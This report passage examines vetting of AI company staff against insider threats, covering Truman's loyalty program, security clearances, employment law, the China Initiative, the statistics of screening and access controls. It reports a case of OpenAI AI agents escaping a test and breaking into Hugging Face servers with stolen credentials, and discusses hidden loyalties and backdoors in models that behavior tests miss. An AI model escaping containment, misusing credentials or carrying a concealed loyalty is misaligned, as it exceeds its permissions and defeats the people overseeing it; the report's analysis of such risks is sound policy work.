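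Real pairs are riskier than that, because one person may recruit the other or a manager may give orders to both. The second person also provides no protection if they approve every change to the training code without reading it, and a skilled saboteur could hide a backdoor in a change that looks routine. Still, the rule works against spies, blackmailed employees and exhausted ones, without anyone having to tell them apart.

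### The two systems compared

| | Security clearance | Reliability vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Leaked secrets, or damage to national security from a sensitive post | Theft, sabotage or an accident involving something dangerous |
| Question asked | Can the government trust this person with its secrets? | Is this person fit to do this dangerous work now? |
| Evidence used | Life history, foreign ties, money, conduct and honesty | Background checks, health, tests and the observations of colleagues |
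| Treatment of doubt | Against the person | Against the person in the Energy Department's program; power plants need "high assurance" |
| Who decides | A federal agency | The Energy Department, or the company or laboratory itself |
| Appeal | Mostly within the executive branch; courts rarely review the reasons | A hearing, an internal review or, in some laboratories, nothing |
| Consequence of failing | Loss of access to secrets, and often of the job | Removal from the dangerous work, often temporary |

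The difference is smaller in practice than the table shows. Everyone in the Human Reliability Program must also hold a "Q" clearance, the Energy Department's highest. The department uses SEAD 4 to decide who may have access to nuclear material as well as to secrets, and SEAD 4 also covers drinking, drugs and mental health. But a person cleared by the security officials can still fail the reliability review, even on the same facts, so the department evidently considers these separate judgments.

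Although reliability vetting is gentler in some ways, it intrudes far more on people's medical lives than an ordinary clearance does. A duty to report any mental condition that needs treatment may discourage some people from getting treated. It is also uncertain how well reliability vetting works. Martin and Mercer note that many personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them.

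A clearance is least effective at stopping people who would do harm without wanting to help an enemy. Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, held one. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Nothing suggests he was working for a foreign power. A panel of experts who later read his psychiatric records thought that his history should have kept him away from anthrax and that the Army had missed the signs. If the FBI was right, better reliability checks might have stopped him.

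Ana Montes, the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years because she opposed American policy in Latin America. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists her among insiders who had authorized access to highly classified information. She was disciplined and good at her job, and she took almost no money, so a supervisor looking for drunkenness, debt or angry outbursts would have found little. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996 and a security official interviewed her, but she admitted nothing, and the FBI did not arrest her until 2001.

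Montes's clearance did not stop her from spying either. She took no documents home. She memorized what she read at work and typed it up in her apartment, so searching her bag would have revealed nothing. A spy could steal an AI company's research ideas in the same way, but not its model weights, because nobody can memorize billions of numbers. Even a spy who had passed every check would have to copy the file, and the company could require a second person to approve the copy.

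## What may employers and the government lawfully ask of AI staff?

Truman's loyalty boards were part of the government, so the people they accused could at least argue that the boards had violated the Constitution. The First and Fifth Amendments restrict only the government, so an engineer dismissed by a private AI company usually can't make that argument. *Robel* stopped Congress from barring Communists from working at a private shipyard, but the ruling did not prevent the shipyard's owner from firing them.

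Employment law is the main limit on what a private company may ask of its staff, but its default rule favors employers. In almost every state, including California, a company may dismiss an employee at any time without giving a reason, unless a contract or statute forbids it.

### When a company's decision becomes the government's

The Constitution can still apply to a private company's decision if the government is responsible for it, which lawyers call "state action." The usual test comes from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), which concerned nursing homes that moved patients to cheaper care. The state paid the patients' bills and reduced their benefits after a move. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held that the decisions were private, because the state had neither forced them nor encouraged them so strongly that they counted as its own. On the same day, in *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, the Court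 treated dismissals at a private school as private even though public money paid for nearly all its students. Federal contracts alone would therefore not make the government responsible for an AI company's dismissals.

The federal rules in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) allowed railroads to test the breath and urine of employees who broke certain safety rules, but did not require them to. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, still applied to these tests because the government had overridden state laws and union contracts that stood in the way, made plain that it wanted the tests done, and claimed a right to the results. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable.

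Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies keep sensitive evidence to themselves and give AI companies only a recommendation. This arrangement falls between the nursing home and railroad cases. If a company weighs the advice and decides for itself, the decision is probably private. It would look much more like the government's decision if an agency hinted that contracts or export licenses depended on it. After the Commerce Department locked out Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026, even a fairly subtle hint would be enough. The Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private companies punish speech for them.

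Departments treated the Loyalty Review Board's recommendations as binding, and an AI company would have little choice but to treat a government recommendation about its staff the same way when it can't evaluate the evidence.

An engineer could also challenge the agency directly, as William Greene did, without showing that her employer had acted for the government. She could point out that under *Greene*, the government needs clear authority to take away someone's profession on secret evidence. The 1960 order gives that authority for access to classified information, but most model weights aren't classified, and Memorandum 11 only offers help with vetting. The agency would reply that it had only given advice, which the company was free to ignore. No court seems to have decided such a case, and the engineer would first have to find out that the recommendation existed.

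### Politics and private employers in California

California gives private employees more political freedom than most states do. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to adopt rules that control employees' political activities or affiliations, or to threaten to fire employees to influence their political activity. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court read "political activity" to cover much more than parties and elections, including campaigning for gay rights.

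An AI company in San Francisco therefore could not lawfully fire an engineer for joining or marching with a group that wants to halt AI development, though it could fire her for giving the group confidential files. It is less clear whether the company could require her to list the groups she belongs to. The statute does not expressly ban the question, but requiring an answer might well discourage people from joining groups, and she could use the requirement as evidence if the company later fired her.

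The California courts have not always been so protective when an employer feared sabotage. In *Black v. Cutter Laboratories* (1955), the state's supreme court refused to enforce an arbitration award that reinstated a Communist clerk at a drug manufacturer. The arbitrators had found that the company really fired her for her union work, but the majority thought it against public policy to put a Communist back in a plant that made medicines. A modern court might not follow the decision, but an AI company that wanted to exclude members of a feared group would probably cite it.

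### Birthplace and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but not by citizenship as such. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), after a Texas clothing maker refused to hire a Mexican citizen. Congress filled part of that gap in 1986 with an immigration law that protects citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and asylees from discrimination over their citizenship status in hiring and firing. People on work visas do not get this protection.

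The workers protected by the 1986 law are almost the same as those for whom export law requires no license, so a company can usually obey both laws. It may keep a French engineer on a work visa away from controlled technology until it has a license for her, but it may not use the export rules as a reason to hire only citizens or to treat permanent residents worse. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department objected to the extra documents the company had demanded from permanent residents for its export checks.

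Both laws have security exceptions. Under Title VII, an employer may turn away someone who has not met a security requirement that a statute or executive order attaches to the job, so a defense contractor can reject an engineer who has no clearance. The 1986 law lets an employer require citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract calls for it. Neither exception covers a rule that a company makes on its own. Memorandum 11 does not require AI companies to exclude anyone, so a company that refused to hire people born in China because it feared espionage could not rely on the memorandum.

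Title VII also contains a clause, left over from the period this report describes, that denies its protection to members of the Communist Party of the United States but does not mention the Chinese Communist Party.

A company may ask about foreign ties if it is careful about whom it asks. For example, it could ask everyone who can move model weights the same questions about travel, relatives and outside income. Asking only the staff with Chinese names would be plain discrimination. Even if everyone is asked, the questions will count against some nationalities more than others, so a company that relies on the answers should be able to explain how they bear on the risk in the particular job.

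Reliability vetting raises a separate problem because it depends on medical information. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical examinations, including many psychological tests, before a job offer. It allows them for existing staff only when they are job-related and the business needs them. Nuclear plants can justify such tests by citing federal rules that require them, but AI companies have no equivalent rules to cite. A 1988 federal law also stops most private employers from screening applicants with lie detectors, which intelligence agencies use routinely.

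### Should a candidate see the report on her?

Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) covers background reports that an employer buys from an outside investigator. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover and get her written permission, and she may request a copy of the report. If she disputes something in the report, the investigator must recheck it.

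In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) asked Congress to override the act so that technology companies could check employees for foreign influence. Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He argued that companies currently have no way to know whether a person they are hiring draws a second salary from a program tied to the Chinese military. A counterintelligence check might reveal this, but he thought companies should not share the results with the candidate.

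He gave this argument only a sentence, but it is reasonable. A candidate working for an intelligence service could learn from the report which part of her cover story had failed, and the service could send the next candidate with a better one.

Lyons, however, overstated the law in telling the senators that ICRAA "prevents companies from conducting these assessments." The act requires notice and consent but does not ban the assessments. Investigators may generally withhold the names of people they interviewed. An employer who suspects an employee of misconduct can commission a report without telling the employee first, so the act mostly affects routine screening rather than investigations of suspected spies.

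The best argument for letting people see their reports is that investigators make mistakes. Under Truman, the FBI investigated some people only because they shared a name with a suspect. Chinese names are especially easy to confuse because different names often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. If a report wrongly says an engineer attended a Chinese military university, she can produce her real diploma within a day or two, provided she sees the report. Otherwise, she will know only that the company has lost interest in her.

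Just Security suggests a narrower change than Lyons did. Congress would override only the procedural requirements that obstruct vetting, and only for defined, sensitive AI roles. That is easier to defend, but overriding California's act would not be enough, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires consent, and an employer who buys a report must normally give the person a copy before rejecting her because of it. Removing legal obstacles to vetting, as the government did for the railroads in *Skinner*, would also give an employee a better argument that the vetting was the government's own act.

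A sensible compromise would let investigators withhold their sources and methods but require them to disclose the facts they allege. The 1960 order on contractors' clearances does roughly this. The compromise would not satisfy Lyons completely, because some facts reveal their source.

Another of Lyons's proposals resembles the Attorney General's List. The executive branch would designate particular foreign talent programs, front businesses and similar bodies as espionage organizations, and it would be a crime to knowingly take money or another material benefit from one. Lyons wrote that the offense would cover the transaction, "not association, not membership, not speech," unlike item (f) of Truman's order. He also wanted Chinese researchers under pressure from their government to be able to report the pressure and receive protection.

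Lyons thought companies needed such a law as a "hook" for dismissing employees who had joined these programs. But a California employer can already dismiss someone for concealing a second salary. Lyons's main example was the chemist Charles Lieber, who he said received $50,000 a month from a Chinese university. In 2021 a jury convicted Lieber under existing law of lying to federal investigators and of tax offenses.

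### What the government has been asking its own applicants

The law limits what federal agencies may ask people, as a recent case about hiring illustrates. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, introduced a "Merit Hiring Plan" with four essay questions for applicants to the career civil service. The third question, quoted in a complaint published by Democracy Forward (2025), was how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities." Applicants were to pick one or two orders or priorities "significant to you" and explain how they would help carry them out.

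The plan applied to all but the lowest grades, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025) reports that the essay questions had appeared in more than 5,800 job listings by November 2025, including listings for a meat cutter at the Defense Department and a laundry worker at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

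Three unions sued in Massachusetts on November 6, 2025, arguing that the question forced applicants to profess support for the president or risk being turned down, and that political appointees could read the answers. The unions relied on three U.S. Supreme Court decisions, *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), *Branti v. Finkel* (1980) and *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), which bar the government from hiring or firing most employees because of their party politics.

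The government replied that the questions were not mandatory and told the judge there was no evidence that this one hurt anyone's chances, according to Law360's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Kupor et al*. It could fairly add that civil servants must carry out a president's lawful policies whether they like them or not. That would justify asking a senior official how she would implement a policy, but it hardly justifies asking a laundry worker to name a favorite policy.

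On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole blocked the "favorite EO" question on federal job applications. By then it had appeared in over 70,000 job postings, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement by one of the groups representing the unions. The order lasts only while the case continues. *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026) reports that O'Toole also found he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had.

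The unions call this a "loyalty question," but it differs from the one Truman's boards asked, which was about loyalty to the United States. Someone can be loyal to the country and still think a president's executive orders are foolish.

The same constitutional limits would apply to a federal agency that vetted AI companies' staff, as would the Privacy Act, on which the unions also rely. The Act restricts the records that agencies may keep about how people exercise their First Amendment rights. With limited exceptions, it protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would do little for engineers on work visas, whom an agency would probably most want to check.

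### Telling outsiders

AI staff can also lose their jobs over what they tell other people. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed."

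California has since granted part of what they wanted. A law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. An older California statute protects employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their superiors. Federal trade-secret law also lets people report a suspected violation by disclosing secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer. None of these laws gives general protection to an employee who goes to a newspaper or an outside research group.

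That gap may matter in the case of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Two of the researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

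The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) reports that the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it did not say publicly what each person had done.

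*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes the four-page letter the researchers published on October 8 and their individual accounts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT staff never removed it even though she asked them to when she no longer needed it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, believed OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three also denied leaking concerns about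 OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

These accounts conflict on an important point, because OpenAI did not link the firings to the researchers' dealings with METR when Forlini asked about them. Korbak's messages to METR would probably show whether he exceeded what his job allowed, but they are not public. Wang's explanation accounts for why she had the access but does not establish whether she used it after she stopped needing it. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping quiet about former employees, but its silence prevents outsiders from checking the accusation.

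OpenAI's complaint was about trust, and none of the public accusations involves a foreign power or any other hidden allegiance. An employer in California needs very little more than a complaint about trust to dismiss someone. OpenAI did not even owe the researchers the written charges and hearing that Truman's order gave federal employees. The letter says some of their former colleagues are "afraid to speak" as a result.

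Whistleblower law might not help Korbak much, since METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. His better argument is that OpenAI had invited METR in and given him the job of talking to it, so he wasn't whistleblowing. If he had taken a safety concern to the California attorney general instead, the 2026 law might have protected him, provided he had reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic.

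## Would vetting AI staff repeat the faults of 1947?

A screen for disloyalty can wrongly pass a disloyal person or wrongly flag a loyal one. If disloyal people are very rare, nearly everyone it flags will be loyal, even if it judges most people correctly.

### Why most flags would be false

The table below assumes that a screen flags 80 percent of disloyal employees and 5 percent of loyal ones. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for background checks. The first group is the federal workforce of 1947, with Attorney General Clark's two dozen Communists all counted as disloyal. The second is 3,000 AI staff, of whom five are assumed to have a hidden allegiance.

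| | Federal employees, 1947 | AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 2,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Disloyal | 24 | 5 |
| Disloyal and flagged | 19 | 4 |
| Loyal but flagged | about 100,000 | 150 |
| Disloyal share of those flagged | about 1 in 5,200 | about 1 in 38 |

The screen is 16 times as likely to flag a disloyal person as a loyal one (80 divided by 5), so in both groups a flag multiplies the odds of disloyalty by 16. The results differ because the starting odds were about 1 to 83,000 in 1947 and are about 1 to 600 in the AI example.

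Screening a smaller group doesn't make a flag more likely to be correct unless the group also has a larger share of disloyal people. If AI staff were disloyal as rarely as Clark thought federal employees were, a group of 3,000 would probably contain nobody disloyal, and all 150 or so flags would be false. AI staff could plausibly include a larger share because spies look for people with valuable access, but the figure of five is still a guess.

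A company can follow up on the 154 flagged people one at a time, which Truman's FBI could hardly have done for 100,000. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about three disloyal employees and seven or eight loyal ones would still be flagged. But the mistakes are often related. For example, if the first check flagged an engineer because of her relatives in China, the second will find the same relatives.

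Narrowing the group further makes the flags more accurate. Suppose only 50 people can reach the model weights and one of them is disloyal. The screen will probably flag that person and two or three loyal colleagues, so about one in four flagged people would be disloyal. That is enough to justify a careful inquiry, but if a company dismissed everyone flagged, most of the people it dismissed would still be loyal.

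*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, gives a similar example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumes a lie detector more accurate than the Council thought any real one would be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail, of whom 1,598 are loyal. If they set it to spare loyal employees, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. At the more sensitive setting, the test wrongly fails 16 percent of loyal employees, so the 5 percent assumed above may be too low.

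The proportion of spies mattered more than the test's accuracy or the threshold examiners chose. In one National Research Council calculation, half of the suspects tested were guilty, and someone who failed had an 81 percent chance of being deceptive. With the same test, that chance was 0.4 percent when only one person in a thousand was guilty. Investigators who start from an incident, as OpenAI's did when they found the recorder behind the television, therefore have much better odds than those who screen everyone.

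The Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. It thought the polygraph might deter some spies, but warned that too much faith in it could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. It also found evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups may react to the test as liars do. That finding should worry any company thinking of testing its Chinese staff. The Energy Department later narrowed its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

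### How close is the resemblance?

Critics of AI vetting can argue that a program like Truman's would probably repeat its faults. Truman's program judged people by their associations, harmed loyal employees, and is not known to have exposed any spies. This argument is strong only where the programs are similar, and current proposals differ a good deal from Truman's order.

| | Truman's program | Current proposals for AI staff |
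|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every civilian employee and applicant | Light checks for most staff, closer ones for those with sensitive access |
| Criteria | Mostly ties to listed organizations | Foreign contacts, money, conduct and honesty, and in one proposal mental health treatment and social media |
| Evidence | FBI reports, often from unnamed informants | Questionnaires, records and monitoring, with some evidence possibly held back by the government |
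| Appeal | A hearing and two further stages | Not specified |
| Spread to other employers | Wide, through a published list | No published list, but few employers to choose from |

Scope is the biggest improvement. Under the tiers that Just Security published, nobody would ask an office manager about her friends.

The proposed criteria improve on those of 1947 in some ways but not others. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda by researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and other organizations, suggests adapting government investigations that cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, employment and social media. Some of these subjects are more relevant to spying than a bookshop membership was, but each extra subject is another chance to flag someone loyal. If six inquiries each wrongly flagged 2 percent of loyal people, independently of one another,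 about 11 percent of loyal people would be flagged at least once. Checking social media could also bring back the mailing-list evidence of the 1950s, since following an account takes even less commitment than getting a newsletter.

Truman's order provided for appeals, but neither Just Security's article nor the section on background checks in *AI Security Priorities* describes an appeals process. A company could easily fix this by giving an engineer the allegation in writing, letting her answer it, and having someone outside her chain of command decide. Without these steps, she would have fewer formal rights than Dorothy Bailey had under the order, although those rights did little to help Bailey.

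A new blacklist could arise without anyone publishing it. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for AI companies to share information about security incidents, and it lists insider risk among their shared threats. It suggests anonymizing the reports, which is important because so few companies train frontier models that an engineer privately named to two or three of them might never work on one again. A company can usefully warn others that a false recruiter is approaching engineers without naming anyone who talked to him.

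Some differences from 1947 favor vetting. Few people can copy a frontier model's weights, and a copy can't be recalled. The threat to technology companies is also well documented. *AI Security Priorities* describes North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, sometimes with the help of "laptop farms," where accomplices keep company laptops running so that the workers appear to be in the United States. Soviet espionage was also real in 1947, but most of the people investigated under Truman's program had nothing a spy would want.

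Even so, perhaps a company should not spend most of its effort on vetting. The industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place them among the ten most important measures.

### Five employees

The table shows how five hypothetical people at an AI company would probably fare under the 1947 criteria, the current security clearance guidelines, and the kind of reliability vetting used at nuclear plants. It does not apply the rule that people with clearances must normally be US citizens.

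| Employee | 1947 criteria | Clearance guidelines | Reliability vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher whose parents live in China | Probably passes, unless a board treats family ties as sympathetic association | A hard individual assessment | Passes |
| A member of a group campaigning to pause AI | Faces charges if the Attorney General lists the group | Passes if the group is lawful and peaceful | Passes |
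| An engineer hiding payments from abroad | Passes unless he has served another government | Probably fails | May fail for dishonesty |
| An executive who could make a model serve him | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| An employee devoted to an AI system | Passes | Passes unless he has broken rules | Colleagues might notice |

The researcher with parents in China has done nothing wrong, but someone could threaten her family. Truman's order allowed the Attorney General to list foreign organizations, so a similar order today could be used to list the Chinese Communist Party. The party has about 100 million members, so listing it would give a board grounds to question a great many Chinese families. The clearance guidelines are more useful here because they focus on whether anyone could put pressure on her. Reliability vetting would not single her out, but its emphasis on reporting trouble early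 could help if Chinese officials ever visited her parents.

The campaigner shows item (f) at its worst, because her membership could have been the only evidence against her if the Attorney General had listed her group. A clearance official would look for force or illegal methods, so blocking an office entrance might lead to questions, but handing out leaflets should not. She might conceivably sabotage a training run, or be the first to report that a colleague had tampered with one, but her membership is poor evidence of either.

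The engineer is the only one of the five whose known conduct gives the company a good reason to act. He has hidden a financial tie, and the clearance guidelines treat concealment as a serious concern. But the money could be a salary from a military laboratory, or a fee for two lectures that he was too embarrassed or careless to mention. Truman's investigators might have missed the tie, since they mainly looked for political ties and the order did not require employees to disclose outside income.

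All three systems miss the executive, who is a loyal citizen with no suspicious associates, may already hold a clearance, and is calm, sober and punctual. *AI Integrity* warns that senior leaders can pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to check them. It cites Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of where concentrated power without accountability can lead. None of those cases involved a foreign power, and a test of national loyalty would have been useless.

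A loyalty board would have had trouble classifying an employee devoted to an AI system, since a model is neither a government nor an organization. Reliability vetting has the best chance of noticing him, because his colleagues see him every day. But many people at AI companies talk to models for hours and speak of them warmly, so his devotion would be hard to distinguish from enthusiasm for the job until he improperly copies a file or grants an agent permissions it shouldn't have.

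### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. It was fairer than Truman's program in one important way, since prosecutors had to prove their cases in open court. But prosecutors looked for offenses among people with ties to one country, so the initiative is the best recent evidence of how such targeting affects scientists.

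Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, report that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. The department mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin over "research integrity," typically for not disclosing a Chinese affiliation on a grant application.

Many of the cases failed. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a professor of engineering at MIT, over affiliations he had allegedly left out of a grant application. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped the charges and acknowledged that he had not unlawfully concealed anything, according to the National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed*. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was acquitted. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes significant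 damage to both men's careers.

In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped its case against Juan Tang, a cancer researcher accused of lying on her visa application about serving in the Chinese military, days before her trial. It dropped four similar cases the next day, as WilmerHale's *DOJ's "China Initiative" Falters* (2021) recounts. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, had not told two federal agencies about a part-time job at a Chinese university. *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) reports that a judge acquitted him of fraud because prosecutors could not show a scheme to deprive anyone of anything. In 2024 an appeals court overturned his remaining conviction, for making a false statement.

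The initiative also produced some guilty verdicts for clear economic espionage, while others concerned what looked like minor administrative offenses, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) reports that, outside the universities, prosecutors had won four convictions or guilty pleas in 16 espionage and trade-secret cases by September 2021. Some of the other 12 cases were presumably still pending, so these figures don't give a final conviction rate.

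Matthew Olsen, who ended the initiative, explained why in a speech (Olsen 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*). He still considered the Chinese government a uniquely serious threat and believed that real security concerns had driven the prosecutions. But he said that grouping the cases by country had created "a harmful perception that the department applies a lower standard" to people with ties to China. His division would now consider whether a researcher had intended to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether it related to national or economic security. Voluntarily correcting an old disclosure would count against prosecution.

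An AI company could borrow that last rule by giving all staff a month to declare outside income and foreign affiliations without penalty. An engineer who had received two lecture fees would probably declare them, but someone with a secret salary probably would not. If the company later discovered the salary, it could no longer attribute that person's silence to carelessness.

The initiative frightened many scientists who were never under investigation. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for them, usually because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute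 to American leadership in science.

These figures are probably too high, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was not random, and people who felt strongly were more likely to answer. Respondents were also nearly as afraid of anti-Asian violence as of government investigations. Few scientists actually left. The number returning to China had been rising for years before 2018, though it rose faster afterward in most fields. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a center for computer vision and learning at UCLA, returned and became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. He may have had other reasons to go, since China was offering returning scientists money and prestige.

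A parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, provides better evidence. In August 2018 the NIH urged universities to look for undisclosed foreign support, and by July 2021 its inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists, nine in ten of them over ties to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had earlier worked with colleagues in China with about 78,000 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the number of papers the first group published fell by only about 2 percent relative to the second's, but citations to the first group's work fell by about 10 percent.

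The two groups had followed similar paths until a gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. Covid restrictions in China may explain some of the later decline. But Asian scientists were affected more, and several of the twelve researchers Jia and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start new projects with Chinese partners. The study covers tens of thousands of people, while the NIH investigated a few hundred, so most of the damage must have occurred among scientists who were never accused. NIH director Monica Bertagnolli later acknowledged, in a statement quoted in the medical commentary *Pandora's Box*, that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

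*'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports claims by lawyers and activists that the Trump administration is again targeting Chinese scientists. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, said that most of the new investigations had not led to charges, according to *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026). Fisher is hardly neutral, and it is too early to judge cases that haven't reached court. But if an AI company now asks its Chinese staff about their relatives, those staff have reason to fear who might see their answers.

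### "Even one insider," premise by premise

Clark's claim that even one disloyal person was a serious threat is the best argument for vetting AI staff closely. The argument depends on five premises.

1. One insider could do catastrophic harm. The objection is that most employees couldn't. Defenders can accept this and limit the argument to people with access to the weights or the training, and to staff who could give themselves that access, such as the engineers who run the permission system.

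2. Some insiders have a hidden allegiance or will acquire one. A skeptic can point out that in the two best-known AI cases, prosecutors have not proved that a foreign government was in charge. The reply is that the public never hears about a successful spy, and that Soviet intelligence had at least four agents at Los Alamos. This is fair, but it doesn't tell a company whether to expect five such people or none.

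3. Vetting can find these people. Background checks are good at exposing false identities and fairly good at exposing hidden debts or second jobs. They are much worse at finding a disciplined believer such as Ana Montes. Defenders can reply that checks also deter people from applying or from taking a bribe, but that is as hard to measure as it was for Truman's program.

4. Missing one disloyal insider is worse than wrongly excluding many loyal employees. On some assumptions this is plainly true. Suppose a disloyal insider would certainly cause a loss of $10 billion, and wrongly excluding someone costs $1 million. The company should then exclude all 154 people whom the screen flagged. But the screen also missed one disloyal employee among the 2,846 it passed, so keeping any one of them carries an expected loss of about $3.5 million. By the same reasoning the company should exclude them as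 well and have no staff left. The mistake is to compare exclusion with doing nothing, when there are cheaper precautions.

5. No milder measure would protect the company as well. This is the weakest premise, because a two-person rule for copying the weights would stop a lone spy whoever he worked for. Defenders can answer that controls fail, that people share passwords and that someone has to run the system. They are right about that, so controls don't make vetting unnecessary. They do reduce the number of people a company needs to vet closely and how much it needs to know about them.

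With its premises limited in this way, the argument supports careful checks on a few people and strong controls on what they can do.

### How far can controls replace judgments of loyalty?

Limiting access protects the weights best, because an employee who can't reach them can't steal them, whatever she believes. It also protects the employee. If the researcher with parents in China can't move the weights on her own, a foreign service gains less by threatening her family. The company can tell her that the limit applies to everyone in her job, so she has no reason to take it as an accusation.

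*AI Integrity* recommends that more than one person authorize any change to the training data and any release of a new model. It also recommends logs that nobody can alter, for example on write-once storage, so that if a fault appears months later, investigators can see who changed what. With such logs, the company would not have to ask the campaigner or the AI devotee about their opinions, or stop them from holding those opinions.

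These records can expose attacks such as swapping an approved model for a doctored one. A computer can reduce the file of weights to a short code, called a hash, that changes if any number in the file changes. If the hash of the running model matches that of the approved one, nobody has swapped it. The check is much harder during training because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version to compare them with.

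Monitoring people's actions also produces false alarms. If software wrongly flagged each of 3,000 employees on one working day in a thousand, it would raise about three false alarms a day. But these are much easier to resolve than doubts about loyalty, which an employee cannot quickly dispel and may never be able to. An engineer flagged for copying a file can usually explain why in a few minutes, and her manager can check the answer.

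Checks of the finished model are less reliable. According to *AI Integrity*, tests of a model's behavior are unlikely to uncover a sophisticated secret loyalty. Examining the weights directly works better for simple backdoors, but it takes substantial resources, and attackers can design around it.

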